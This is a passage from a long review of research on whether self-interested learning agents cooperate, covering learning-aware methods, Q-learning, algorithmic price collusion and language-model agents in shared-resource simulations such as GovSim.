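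If both agents use this policy, neither cooperates after a defection, so cooperation soon dies out and both earn 1. But each now faces a responsive partner, with r at 0.7. By the earlier formula, an agent gives up 1 each time it cooperates and gets back about 1.4, so both agents gain by cooperating more, including after a defection. As both become more generous, their payoffs approach 2. Becoming responsive was the difficult step for random learners, and the chance to extort a partner that adapts gives them a selfish reason to take it.

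Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents played many games in a row with an independent learner that updated between games, and they maximised their reward over the whole series. They learned to extort the independent learner, even when they started from permanent defection. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

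Groups reached cooperation only when they contained both independent and learning-aware agents. Permanent mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium in these mixed groups, but groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in it. Meulemans and colleagues explain that learning-aware agents on their own no longer see anyone learn during a series of games, so they cannot discover that their behaviour changes what others do later.

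This also explains why LOLA works and when it stops working. A LOLA learner models its partner as an independent learner that starts from the partner's current policy. If it looks only a few updates ahead, the modelled partner still behaves much like the real one, which is itself trying to extort. The LOLA learner is then pushed both to extort and to accept its partner's terms. If it looks many updates ahead, the modelled partner has moved far from the real one, and only the push to extort remains. Pairs of LOLA learners with long look-ahead earned little because each tried to extort the other and neither gave in. When Meulemans and colleagues paired a policy trained with 20 updates of look-ahead with a new independent learner, the policy successfully extorted that learner, so it had not become an unconditional defector.

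Those results used exact gradients. To get similar ones from sampled games, Meulemans and colleagues had to solve another credit assignment problem. A partner usually learns from a batch of many games at once, so one action in one game has only a tiny effect on its update, but that update then changes its behaviour in every game of the next batch. Their policy gradient adds up these small effects across all the games and needs no access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. Agents trained this way extorted independent learners and cooperated with one another, even though they did not know whom they were facing. Agents with the same network trained with M-FOS, an earlier method that does not balance current and later games correctly, ended up defecting.

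They also tested a two-player version of Cleanup in which an agent could temporarily freeze its rival. Learning-aware agents that trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less than agents trained by other methods. When paired with independent learners, the learning-aware agents left most of the cleaning to their partners. Those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and the agents fought less.

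Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, shows the same two kinds of behaviour. It learns an update rule in advance, which then trains a new random policy using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. After 50 matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an independent learner facing DUOS cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16 per cent. DUOS did this by changing its policy as its partner learned. When Lee and colleagues had it play its final policy from the first match, the independent learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in over 99 per cent of rounds by the end. In the Coin Game, though, the rule that DUOS discovered was practically the same as an ordinary policy gradient, and it did not shape its partners.

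### Ordinary learning among varied partners

All these methods build awareness of the partner's learning into training. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a 2026 paper by Weis and colleagues at Google, shows that agents can learn to cooperate without that built-in awareness. One of its two algorithms is A2C, a standard policy gradient method, and the agents trained with it are independent learners.

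Agents using either algorithm played the 100-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier and could draw on the game's whole history. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy, whose five probabilities, described earlier, were drawn at random for each game. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

Across ten training runs, both A2C and the paper's own prediction-based algorithm came to cooperate with other learners. The researchers then changed one feature of the training at a time:

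| Training | Outcome between learners |
|---|---|
| Learners and random fixed strategies, identity hidden | Cooperation |
| Learners and random fixed strategies, identity revealed | Defection |
| Only another learner | Defection |

The agents in the second row met the same variety of partners but did not need to work out during the game whom they were playing, so variety alone was not enough.

Weis and colleagues explain the result by separating two speeds of learning. An agent that meets many unfamiliar partners has to infer each one's strategy from its moves and adjust within the game, so it behaves like a fast learner even while its network stays fixed. Other agents learn to extort fast learners through slower changes to their own networks between games. Every agent learns at both speeds, so each can extort and be extorted, and the pressure they put on each other leads to cooperation as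 before.

The researchers tested these steps separately. Agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to find good replies within a game. The researchers then froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. Under the payoffs used here, the extorter earned about 1.9 per round with the prediction-based algorithm and about 2.25 with A2C. When two extorters trained against each other, pairs using the prediction-based algorithm moved to cooperation. A2C pairs also moved that way at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

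This result narrows the fourth premise. Ignoring a partner's learning is not enough to make an agent defect, because the same algorithm cooperated or defected depending on its training partners. The evidence is limited to one small two-player game with one obvious way to cooperate. The researchers also tuned A2C's settings, so cooperation may be less reliable with untuned ones. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, so perfectly rational players would reason back from the last round and defect throughout. Weis and colleagues assume that their small networks behave much as they would in an endless game.

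### Is a designed training population a form of support?

This cooperation arguably still depended on outside support, in a broad sense, because the experimenters chose those partners. Two learners that played only each other defected, and they cooperated only when the experimenters had them play half their games against random strategies. That mixture was not part of the original game, and the agents did not create it.

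Including fixed strategies in the population supports cooperation by changing what the agents learn to do, in particular by making them responsive to their partners. This is a different kind of support from a contract or a sanction. The fixed strategies do not systematically reward cooperation or punish defection, since a random strategy is as likely to reward defection as cooperation, and they do not record what anyone did. Each agent still seeks only its own payoff, and nobody enforces anything when two learners meet.

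Lee and colleagues' training involves more help than this. In the basic version, DUOS did 40 per cent of its training against copies of itself, 40 per cent against independent learners, and the rest against partners that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. When it played a copy, both received credit for the average of their two returns. DUOS was therefore not selfish in that part of its training, so its cooperation with copies is weaker evidence about what selfish learners can do. Weis and colleagues' agents received only their own rewards.

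These experiments support the argument if it concludes only that something must be added to two isolated independent learners. They count against the stronger conclusion that selfish learners need enforcement or reputations, because a varied set of training partners was enough for cooperation. Such variety might also arise without anyone designing it. Weis and colleagues point out that large sequence models already train on very diverse behaviour and adapt to recent input, though their experiments did not include such models.

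In the paper's main experiment, the learners that cooperated had trained together, and the random strategies stayed in the mixture throughout. The A2C extorters that relapsed had been training only against each other, which suggests that some learners may need continued variety to keep cooperating. In practice, two companies could each easily generate random strategies, but each would find it hard to train against the other's agent before the two agents met. They would have to hope that cooperation learned with their own agents carried over to an unfamiliar one. This sometimes happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where DUOS agents from different training runs cooperated about as well as identical copies.

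### When agents favour different ways to cooperate

Strangers can cooperate easily in the prisoner's dilemma because there is only one obvious way to do so, but many real problems have several ways to cooperate. Two firms may both gain from a deal and still disagree about the price, and each may have trained its agent to hold out for the terms it considers fair.

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from 2021, study this with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers:

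| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players always choose Bach, their total payoff is highest. If they always choose Stravinsky, their payoffs are equal, and if they alternate, they average 3 and 1.5. A reasonable person could defend any of these. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so this is not a social dilemma. If the agents fail, it is because they cannot settle on the same outcome.

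In one experiment, 40 pairs of LOLA learners trained in a repeated game. Partners that had trained together earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average, and nearly every pair had settled on one of the three good arrangements. When agents from different pairs met, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70. Responsiveness probably made the mismatch worse, because an agent that has learned to punish departures from its own arrangement will punish a partner that is following a different one.

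Stastny and colleagues also tested agents that follow a standard of fairness chosen by their designer and respond to departures from it as tit-for-tat does. An agent trained to maximise the total payoff and one trained to reduce inequality earned exactly 0 together. This problem did not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is best by both standards.

An obvious remedy is to make agents flexible. In another experiment, the agents announced which standards they would accept and chose at random from those they had in common. The payoffs were:

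| | B accepts only highest total | B accepts only equality | B accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts only highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A accepts only equality** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **A accepts either** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents are flexible, A earns 3 and B earns 1.5. But if only B is flexible, A can get 4 by insisting on the highest total, and if only A is flexible, B can get 2 by insisting on equality. If both insist, they get nothing. A flexible agent therefore avoids deadlock but can be exploited.

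*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) extended these tests to a version of the Coin Game that is also a social dilemma. Agents must arrive together to collect some coins, which benefit one agent more than the other. Other coins belong to one agent alone. An agent concerned with equality lets the worse-off agent take some of its own coins, but an agent concerned only with the total treats this as defection and punishes it. Scores fell sharply when separately trained agents had different standards of fairness. They improved when at least one agent could recognise and switch to its partner's standard if that standard was also reasonable, though such an agent again tended to end up with its partner's preferred terms.

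Chicken is a harsher test because the players disagree over the outcome and one can bully the other. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve. In Hutter's version, each gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. When two ordinary learners play, one always ends up giving way. With LOLA, the result depended on η, the assumed size of the partner's learning step. An agent with η at 3 earned 33 on average against one with η at 1, which earned about 10. A higher η had brought no such advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. When both agents used the simplified form of LOLA with a large η, each went straight, expecting the other to learn to swerve, and they crashed.

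Lee and colleagues saw similar crashes in their tournament. M-FOS and SHAPER, another learning-aware method, had trained only against independent learners, which give way under pressure. In Chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER went straight, DUOS did not yield, and the resulting crashes lowered DUOS's score.

The choice of learning method can become a social dilemma. Hutter compared LOLA with SOS, a variant that limits how much a learner tries to influence its partner, in a game where each player picks a number. Each player's payoff rises with its own number, but both lose as the sum of the two numbers moves away from zero. A LOLA learner raises its number because it expects its partner to respond by lowering its own number. Two SOS learners earned more than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. A developer did better by choosing LOLA, whichever method the other developer chose.

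## Cases in which ordinary learners cooperate unaided

If the argument is right, standard learners will settle on defection unless they have outside support. But economists who study pricing software worry that it will learn to cooperate. Two competing sellers face a social dilemma because both earn more if both keep prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. If their pricing programs learned to cooperate, buyers would pay more even though the sellers had never agreed on anything, which economists call algorithmic collusion. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, write that it is most likely legal under current antitrust law.

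*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that pricing programs may learn to collude. In simulated markets, programs using Q-learning learned to keep prices high and to punish rivals that cut theirs. In Germany's petrol market, margins rose after stations adopted learning software, but only where several competitors used it. That pattern is consistent with collusion, though it doesn't show how the programs arrived at it.

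### From permanent defection to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from permanent defection to Pavlov, the win-stay, lose-shift policy described earlier. Their learners remember the previous round, so they keep separate estimates of each action's value after mutual defection, mutual cooperation, and each kind of one-sided defection.

The experiments use a game from Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). Two players have 2 dollars each and choose whether to invest them in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g and is then split equally. With g at 1.8, both get 3.6 dollars if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets 1.8 and the other player gets 3.8. A player who invests loses 0.2 and gives the partner 1.8, nine times as much. In the payoff table used so far, the partner gains only twice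 what the cooperator loses.

Bertrand and colleagues set γ at 0.6, which makes permanent defection worth 5 and permanent cooperation worth 9. Suppose that after mutual defection the learners start by valuing defection at 7 and cooperation at 6, and that after mutual cooperation they value defection at 8.5 and cooperation at 8. They begin by defecting in every situation. Without exploration, learning then goes through three stages:

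1. Both defect, so the only estimate that changes is the one for defecting after mutual defection. It falls from 7 towards 5. Once it drops below 6, both learners try cooperating.
2. They now follow a policy called lose-shift, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects after anything else. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection alternate. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5 towards 6.5, and once it drops below 8, the learners stop doing it.
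3. They have reached Pavlov and cooperate in every round. The estimate for continuing to cooperate rises from 8 towards 9, so they have no reason to switch.

The starting estimates have to be optimistic. If the learners had valued cooperation after mutual defection at 4, the estimate for defecting would have settled at 5 and they would never have tried cooperating. One way to get suitable estimates is to train a learner against a random partner first. It learns to defect, but it also learns to expect more than mutual defection will bring, because its partner cooperates half the time.

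The result also holds with high probability if the learners explore a little and learn in small steps, but the theorem then guarantees only that they reach Pavlov or lose-shift. In the experiments, no run reached cooperation when each player took its less-favoured action 20 per cent of the time.

The proof's biggest assumption is self-play, which here means that both players act from one shared table of estimates. When one tries cooperating after mutual defection, so does the other, and neither learns the payoff from cooperating alone. In the algebra for a single round, an agent's payoff rose with its own cooperation if its partner always cooperated equally often. Self-play guarantees that the two cooperate equally often, so the proof doesn't have to explain how two separate learners would come to try cooperation at the same time.

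Without exploration, self-play also doesn't test Pavlov's rule of punishing a one-sided defection by defecting. The players always make the same move, so one-sided defections never occur, and the players' response to them stays as it was in the starting policy. Bertrand and colleagues' experiment with a neural network is better evidence that this punishment is learned. Its learners explored, and they started to defect after one-sided defections only late in training, when they were already cooperating in the other situations.

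### Separate learners that keep exploring

Meylahn and Schäfer study two Q-learners that keep separate estimates instead of sharing a table. Each learner remembers one round and never stops exploring. Such learners don't settle permanently on any policy, so the question is how much of the time they cooperate.

Random fluctuations can make a learner abandon a policy by reversing which action looks better. This happens more easily when the two estimates are close. Under permanent defection, the difference between them is P − S, what a player loses by cooperating alone. Under Pavlov, the smallest difference is γ(R − P) − (T − R), the later loss from defecting minus the immediate gain. With very little exploration, Pavlov should therefore outlast permanent defection if

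γ > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P).

In the investment game, this threshold is 0.25. Under the paper's full formula, it rises to about 0.31 if learners act at random in 10 per cent of rounds and to about 0.40 at 20 per cent. In the payoff table used so far, the threshold is 2, which no discount factor can reach. More generally, if cooperating always lowers a learner's own payoff by the same amount, a discount factor can reach the threshold only if cooperating raises the partner's payoff by more than three times that amount.

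Simulations support the formula. Meylahn and Schäfer tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with runs of 200 million rounds from ten starting points. They scored how well it predicted whether cooperation or defection would dominate, on a scale where a perfect rule scores 1 and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95. They chose settings for which the starting point mostly stopped mattering within 200 million rounds, so this cooperation doesn't depend on starting with optimistic estimates.

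Grim trigger is the only cooperative equilibrium in Usui and Ueda's analysis for the payoff table used so far, but it almost never appeared in the simulations. An equilibrium can therefore exist at a learner's discount factor even if the learner almost never plays it.

### Cooperation without memory

Learners with no memory can't punish a defection, but they too can cooperate for long periods. Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners each keep only two estimates, one of the value of cooperating and one of the value of defecting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and random actions in 10 per cent of rounds, they mostly defected when g was low but cooperated most of the time when g was high, with brief, irregular lapses into defection.

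Each lapse starts because the learners occasionally explore defection while both are cooperating. A learner that does so earns more and raises its estimate for defecting, and eventually one of them switches. Its partner then does badly by cooperating and soon switches too. Now both earn the low payoff for mutual defection, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They rarely cooperate any more, so their estimates for cooperating hardly change and still reflect the time when both cooperated. Cooperation soon has the higher estimate for both learners, and they return to it at about the same time.

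Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The learners explore independently, but their estimates move together because each learner's payoff depends on what both do. Each learner compares an old estimate of the payoff from cooperating with a cooperator to a recent estimate of the payoff from defecting against a defector. It never properly compares the two actions against the same behaviour by its partner, which would show that defecting always gives a higher payoff.

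The paper analyses an idealised version in which both learners start with the same estimates and learn in tiny steps. If cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, these cycles are possible when the rate of random actions is below

1 − √(c/b).

The limit is about 29 per cent for the payoff table used so far and 67 per cent for the investment game with g at 1.8. Even below the limit, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection.

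The discount factor doesn't appear in this formula, so in the idealised model, learners that give future rewards no weight cooperate as often as patient ones. They therefore can't be cooperating to avoid retaliation. The cycles and this kind of cooperation disappear if learners learn more accurately by updating both estimates after every round, using what the other action would have earned.

### Why it breaks down, and why that takes so long

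Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that cooperation between memoryless Q-learners doesn't last when the learning steps stay at a realistic size and exploration becomes very rare. In the long run, the learners spend almost all their time in mutual defection.

The proof compares how easily the learners can leave each outcome. A single exploratory move can start the process that ends cooperation. Once the players have fully settled into defection, they can leave it only if both explore in the same round. If each player explores once in 100,000 rounds, one or the other does so about every 50,000 rounds, but both explore in the same round only about once every 10 billion rounds.

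The breakdown can take extremely long because exploration can also undo progress towards defection. Whenever a learner tries an action, the Q-learning rule sets a target for it by adding the payoff to the discount factor γ times the learner's best current estimate. If that estimate is 200 and γ is 0.99, even an action that earned 0 gets a target of 198, so a bad choice looks almost as good as the best one. If the estimate is 4 and γ is 0.5, the target is 2, and the learner can easily tell the difference. Xu and Zhao found that in simulated price competition, the time to reach the competitive price grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor.

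In the prisoner's dilemma, learners with γ at 0.99 and very rare exploration ended in mutual defection when run until the outcome stopped changing. This happened even when g was 1.87, where the partner gains about 14 times what the cooperator gives up. A firm or regulator watching such a pair for only a few million rounds could reasonably have concluded that the two had learned to cooperate permanently.

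### How the settings change cooperation

The same change to a learner's settings can have opposite effects depending on whether the learner has memory. The first column below draws on Bertrand and colleagues and on Meylahn and Schäfer, and the second draws on Xu and Zhao's simulations of the investment game.

| Change | One round of memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| Less exploration | More cooperation | Less cooperation, unless b is well above 4c |
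| Smaller learning steps | More cooperation in self-play | Less cooperation |
| Higher discount factor | More cooperation | More cooperation, unless b is well above 4c |

Exploration interrupts the Pavlov strategy, so learners with memory do better when they explore less. Memoryless learners, however, need both players to explore at the same time to return to cooperation after settling into defection. When Xu and Zhao cut the exploration rate from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent, cooperation appeared only when g was at least 1.6, where the partner gains four times what the cooperator gives up. When they also cut the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005, g had to be about 1.8. Banchio and Mantegazza's idealised model predicts more cooperation as exploration falls, so its predictions are unreliable at these settings.

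A high learning rate also has a drawback. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* explains that a higher rate makes an agent forget past experience sooner, though it helps the agent learn from a few examples. The best rate in that study therefore depended on how many neighbours an agent had.

### Defection traps

Many of these results depend on a favourable start. In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) asked whether memoryless learners could recover from a bad one. The payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 2.5 for a lone defector and −0.5 for a lone cooperator. Both learners started by valuing defection slightly above cooperation and played 10,000 rounds.

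Compte calls their situation a trap. If one learner explores cooperation while the other defects, it gets −0.5 and the defector gets 2.5, and both payoffs reinforce defection. To escape, both have to explore cooperation at the same time, and their estimates of its value have to rise enough for them to keep cooperating.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the learners never escaped within 10,000 rounds at any exploration rate Compte tried, up to 20 per cent. A learning rate of 0.5 gave very different results:

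| Random actions | Runs that escaped the trap | Time spent cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4% | 2% |
| 7.5% | 67% | 18% |
| 10% | 92% | 16% |
| 20% | 100% | 7% |

The highest level of cooperation at any setting was 18 per cent. The learners escaped mutual defection only when they explored often and took large learning steps, but with those same settings they soon stopped cooperating.

A cooperative spell usually broke up into what Compte calls a disorganised phase. The two estimates were nearly equal, so the learners kept switching between actions, often at different times. Sometimes this realigned their estimates and both resumed cooperating. If the phase lasted too long, the estimates fell to the level of mutual defection and the learners were trapped again. Random variation in payoffs made escape harder, especially when it affected each learner separately.

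Compte also found a remedy that a selfish designer might choose. The designer adds a small constant to the learner's estimated value of cooperating whenever the learner picks an action. With a learning rate of 0.5 and 10 per cent exploration, two ordinary learners averaged 1.16 per round, while a learner with a 4 per cent bias towards cooperation averaged 1.45 with an unbiased partner. The bias works by helping the pair avoid traps, but it can't be too strong, because an ordinary learner will exploit a partner that always cooperates.

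### Losing cooperation after learning it

Learners can also stop cooperating even when they would gain by continuing. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) continued to train agents that already cooperated. Most of these policy gradient agents had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic often shares layers with the part that chooses actions, so correcting its estimates can change the agent's behaviour by accident.

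Hao and colleagues compared agents whose critic could change the shared layers, agents whose critic could not, and agents without a critic. They also multiplied all rewards by a constant during training. Doubling every reward makes the critic's corrections larger but does not change which policy is best or the grim-trigger threshold.

In one game, two agents each produce one good more efficiently than the other does, and can gain by specialising and trading. The table shows in how many of 60 runs the agents stopped cooperating, meaning that they failed five checks in a row.

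| Rewards multiplied by | Critic changes shared layers | Critic blocked | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

With the game's own rewards, half the pairs with an unblocked critic stopped cooperating. Their incentives can't explain this, because patient agents could sustain cooperation in every version of the game. When Hao and colleagues strengthened the incentive to keep cooperating, the agents were no more likely to do so. Across all the reward scales, agents with an unblocked critic lost cooperation in 60 of 100 runs with the strongest incentive and 45 of 100 with the weakest.

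Agents can lose cooperation even without a critic. In a small two-player version of Cleanup, every run trained with Adam, a popular method for adjusting the size of each update, lost cooperation, with or without a critic. Under plain gradient descent, only agents with an unblocked critic and the largest rewards lost cooperation, and they did so in 11 of 20 runs. Free-riding can earn an agent more reward in Cleanup, so some of the agents trained with Adam may have correctly learned to defect. In the trading game, no run lost cooperation under plain gradient descent.

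### Reciprocity or a by-product of learning

Learners that cooperate through reciprocity would continue to do so even if they knew exactly what defecting would lead to, because their partners' responses make defecting worse for them than cooperating. If their cooperation instead depends on a mistaken estimate of those consequences, they would stop cooperating once they knew the true ones.

Meylahn and Schäfer's learners pass this test when they play Pavlov. A learner that defects loses the other's cooperation in the next round, and in the games where Pavlov dominates, it loses more than it gained by defecting. Bertrand and colleagues' learners end up with the same policy, so their cooperation is also reciprocal in this sense, though they are certain to reach it only if they share a table.

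The memoryless learners fail the test. Xu and Zhao prove that if such learners update their estimates for both actions after each round, they always end in mutual defection, even without exploration. Compte's short cooperative spells also come from memoryless learners. Usui and Ueda's Q-learner that cooperated at γ = 0.2 fails too, because it stopped cooperating once it had enough experience of defecting.

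Economists still disagree about the pricing experiments. Meylahn and Schäfer describe work arguing that the apparent punishments are an artefact of letting exploration die out, which leaves learners stuck in their current behaviour. Their own results show that reciprocal cooperation can survive constant exploration in the prisoner's dilemma, but don't resolve the dispute about the simulated markets.

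The by-product cases are counterexamples to the claim that independent learners always defect, and high prices harm buyers whichever kind of cooperation causes them. But these cases give little reason to expect cooperation from better learners, because this kind of cooperation disappears when learners have better information. The reciprocal cases are a more serious problem for the argument because they show that two selfish learners can sometimes cooperate for most of a very long run with only one round of memory and no contract, reputation or specially chosen partners.

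The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that independent learners don't reliably find or keep cooperation, even when each would gain by keeping it. Whether they do depends heavily on the payoffs and on details of the learning method. Defection remains the best guess for learners without memory over a long enough run, and for learners with one round of memory when the partner gains less than about three times what the cooperator gives up. The Q-learning results that count against the original conclusion come from two-player games in which cooperating takes a single action. They don't show that the same learners would cooperate in five-player Cleanup, where several agents have to learn a sequence of actions together.

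## Language-model agents: reasoning about the future, then training for reward

The learners described so far start out knowing nothing about apples, rivers or partners. Developers train a large language model to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, some of it about fisheries and free-riders, and then to follow instructions. The model becomes an agent when a program describes a situation to it in words and carries out the action it writes in reply. Many such models can explain why an overfished lake collapses without learning this through trial and error. If agents defect mainly because they can't connect their actions to delayed consequences or rarely discover cooperation by chance, language-model agents should do much better.

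Whether language-model agents cooperate depends on knowledge, forecasting and motive, which are easy to confuse. An agent may know that cooperation benefits the group. It may be able to forecast how its own action will affect the resource and its partners. It may also have a reason to act on that knowledge or forecast, either because its goal is the group's welfare or because restraint serves its own interests. An agent with the knowledge but no motive could accurately describe how overfishing makes a fishery collapse and still overfish.

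### GovSim and the fishing lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known scenario, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The program then announces all the catches, and the agents discuss them. The fish left in the lake double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

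The agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake of 100 tons, or 10 each, because the remaining 50 double to 100. Each agent then catches 120 tons over the year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each agent's total for the year is 20 tons. Trying to take 12 tons each a month is nearly as bad. The stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, which leaves only 8 tons each in the third month and a total of 32 tons each.

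A selfish agent still has some reason to overfish. One extra ton caught now leaves the lake 2 tons short next month. If all five agents restore the stock by sharing a 2-ton cut equally, the overfisher gives up 0.4 tons and gains 0.6 tons overall. Overfishing hurts the overfisher only if the others respond by catching more, or if nobody restores the stock, since the shortfall then doubles every month. So an agent needs to forecast its partners' behaviour as well as the fish stock.

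The 15 models did poorly at sustaining the shared resource. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three scenarios with the same arithmetic: the lake, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 per cent, and most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month.

To find out why, Piatti and colleagues tested the skills involved separately. Models choosing a catch on their own picked a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. Those that did better on this test lasted longer in the simulation, as did those that were better at working out the sustainable limit from a guess about the others' catches. The researchers concluded that most models failed because they could not simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions. The correlations are strong, but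 larger models tend to be better at most things, so almost any test of ability might have predicted survival.

The researchers also tried universalization, a remedy from moral philosophy that asks "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, groups survived four months longer, and each agent collected 29 more units. The stated amount was the sustainable limit, which the agents would otherwise have had to calculate, and even a purely selfish agent could use it. The result is therefore better evidence that the agents lacked a forecast than that they lacked a moral reason to cooperate.

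Discussion also helped. Among the more successful models, agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22 per cent more. But the agents' agreements were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

### The same arithmetic, with trash instead of fish

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months every time. The smaller models again collapsed within a month or two, but adding the universalization sentence was enough for several of them, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to last the full year.

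The researchers then changed the story but kept the mathematics of the fishing problem. The agents now shared a house where trash piled up, and each had to give up some of its time to remove it. Only three of the eleven models had lasted 12 months in every run with fish, but eight did so with trash, including GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in the first month.

Weak forecasting alone can't explain that difference, since the consequences were equally hard to calculate in both stories. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents may work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. They also noticed that agents discussed taking turns in the trash scenario but never in the fishing one. Models are trained on a great deal of text about housemates sharing chores, and I expect this explains more of the difference than loss avoidance does, though the experiment doesn't separate the two.

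In mixed groups, one agent could learn from another within a conversation. A GPT-4o-mini agent placed with four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month, then agreed to another agent's proposed limit of 10 tons, and the group survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year. With four, the lake was usually empty before the single DeepSeek-V3 agent could persuade anyone.

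### Newer models in the commons

Later tests removed some of this help. For example, *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of GovSim without discussion or the universalization hint.

 The agents in *Theory of Scene* have only the current stock and the record of past catches to go on.

Several newer models can manage a commons without talking. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool that starts at 120 dollars and doubles after each of 12 rounds, up to its original size. Five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5 and o3, kept the pool from collapsing in every run. But agents have less to gain from taking more here than in GovSim's lake. Each round, an agent earns 1 point for every 3 dollars it takes, plus a quarter point for every dollar left in the pool. Taking 3 dollars therefore earns it 1 point but immediately loses it 0.75, a net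 gain of only 0.25.

Cooperation broke down when one agent had more power. In one version, three "peasants" choose first, and a "king" can then take as much of the remainder as it likes. Across eleven models, the survival rate fell by an average of 72.7 per cent compared with the version where agents had equal power. No run with GPT-5 lasted the full 12 rounds.

A selfish king earns more over the whole game by holding back. Suppose each peasant takes a sustainable 15 dollars, leaving 75. A king that takes all 75 earns 25 points, and the game is effectively over. A king that takes 15 earns 5 points, plus 15 for the 60 it leaves, and can repeat this every round for a total of 240. GPT-4o-mini still took about 96 per cent of what remained, although it had chosen the sustainable amount in every question of a separate test. All six models in the main comparison preferred a sustainable plan to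 an immediate grab in at least 92 per cent of questions. The models could give the right answer when asked and still not act on it, even though this lowered their own scores.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether selfishness was to blame. Four copies of a model act as electricity users with solar-style daytime surpluses and a shared energy reserve. Each needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and has 7.25 to spare from the day, so together they are 11 kWh short. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. The study varied that peak rate from 13.75 down to 9.17 kWh per round.

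Each agent was told to maintain its own supply and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents could not talk or see one another's withdrawals, and they did not know the run would last 24 rounds. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it refilled quickly, but at the slowest refill rate they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. If wear on the reserve is ignored, each agent could have prevented this by cutting its night-time use by about 0.46 kWh, or less than 5 per cent.

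For comparison, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what selfish agents would do if each maximised its own discounted service. Agents with a discount factor of 0.95 (an effective horizon of 20 rounds) preserved the reserve, while those with a discount factor of 0.90 (10 rounds) drained it much as the language models had. The language models therefore behaved like selfish agents whose impatience hurt their own interests.

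That doesn't mean the agents had a discount factor of 0.90, because poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern. Mistrust could too, because an agent that expects the others to drain the reserve gains little by saving energy for them. The calculation covered only policies that use fixed fractions of energy in every round, but it does show that self-interest alone didn't require the agents to empty the reserve.

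### Cooperating without a reason

An agent that cooperates may not be responding to its incentives either. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) used a collective-risk game in which six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys it with probability p.

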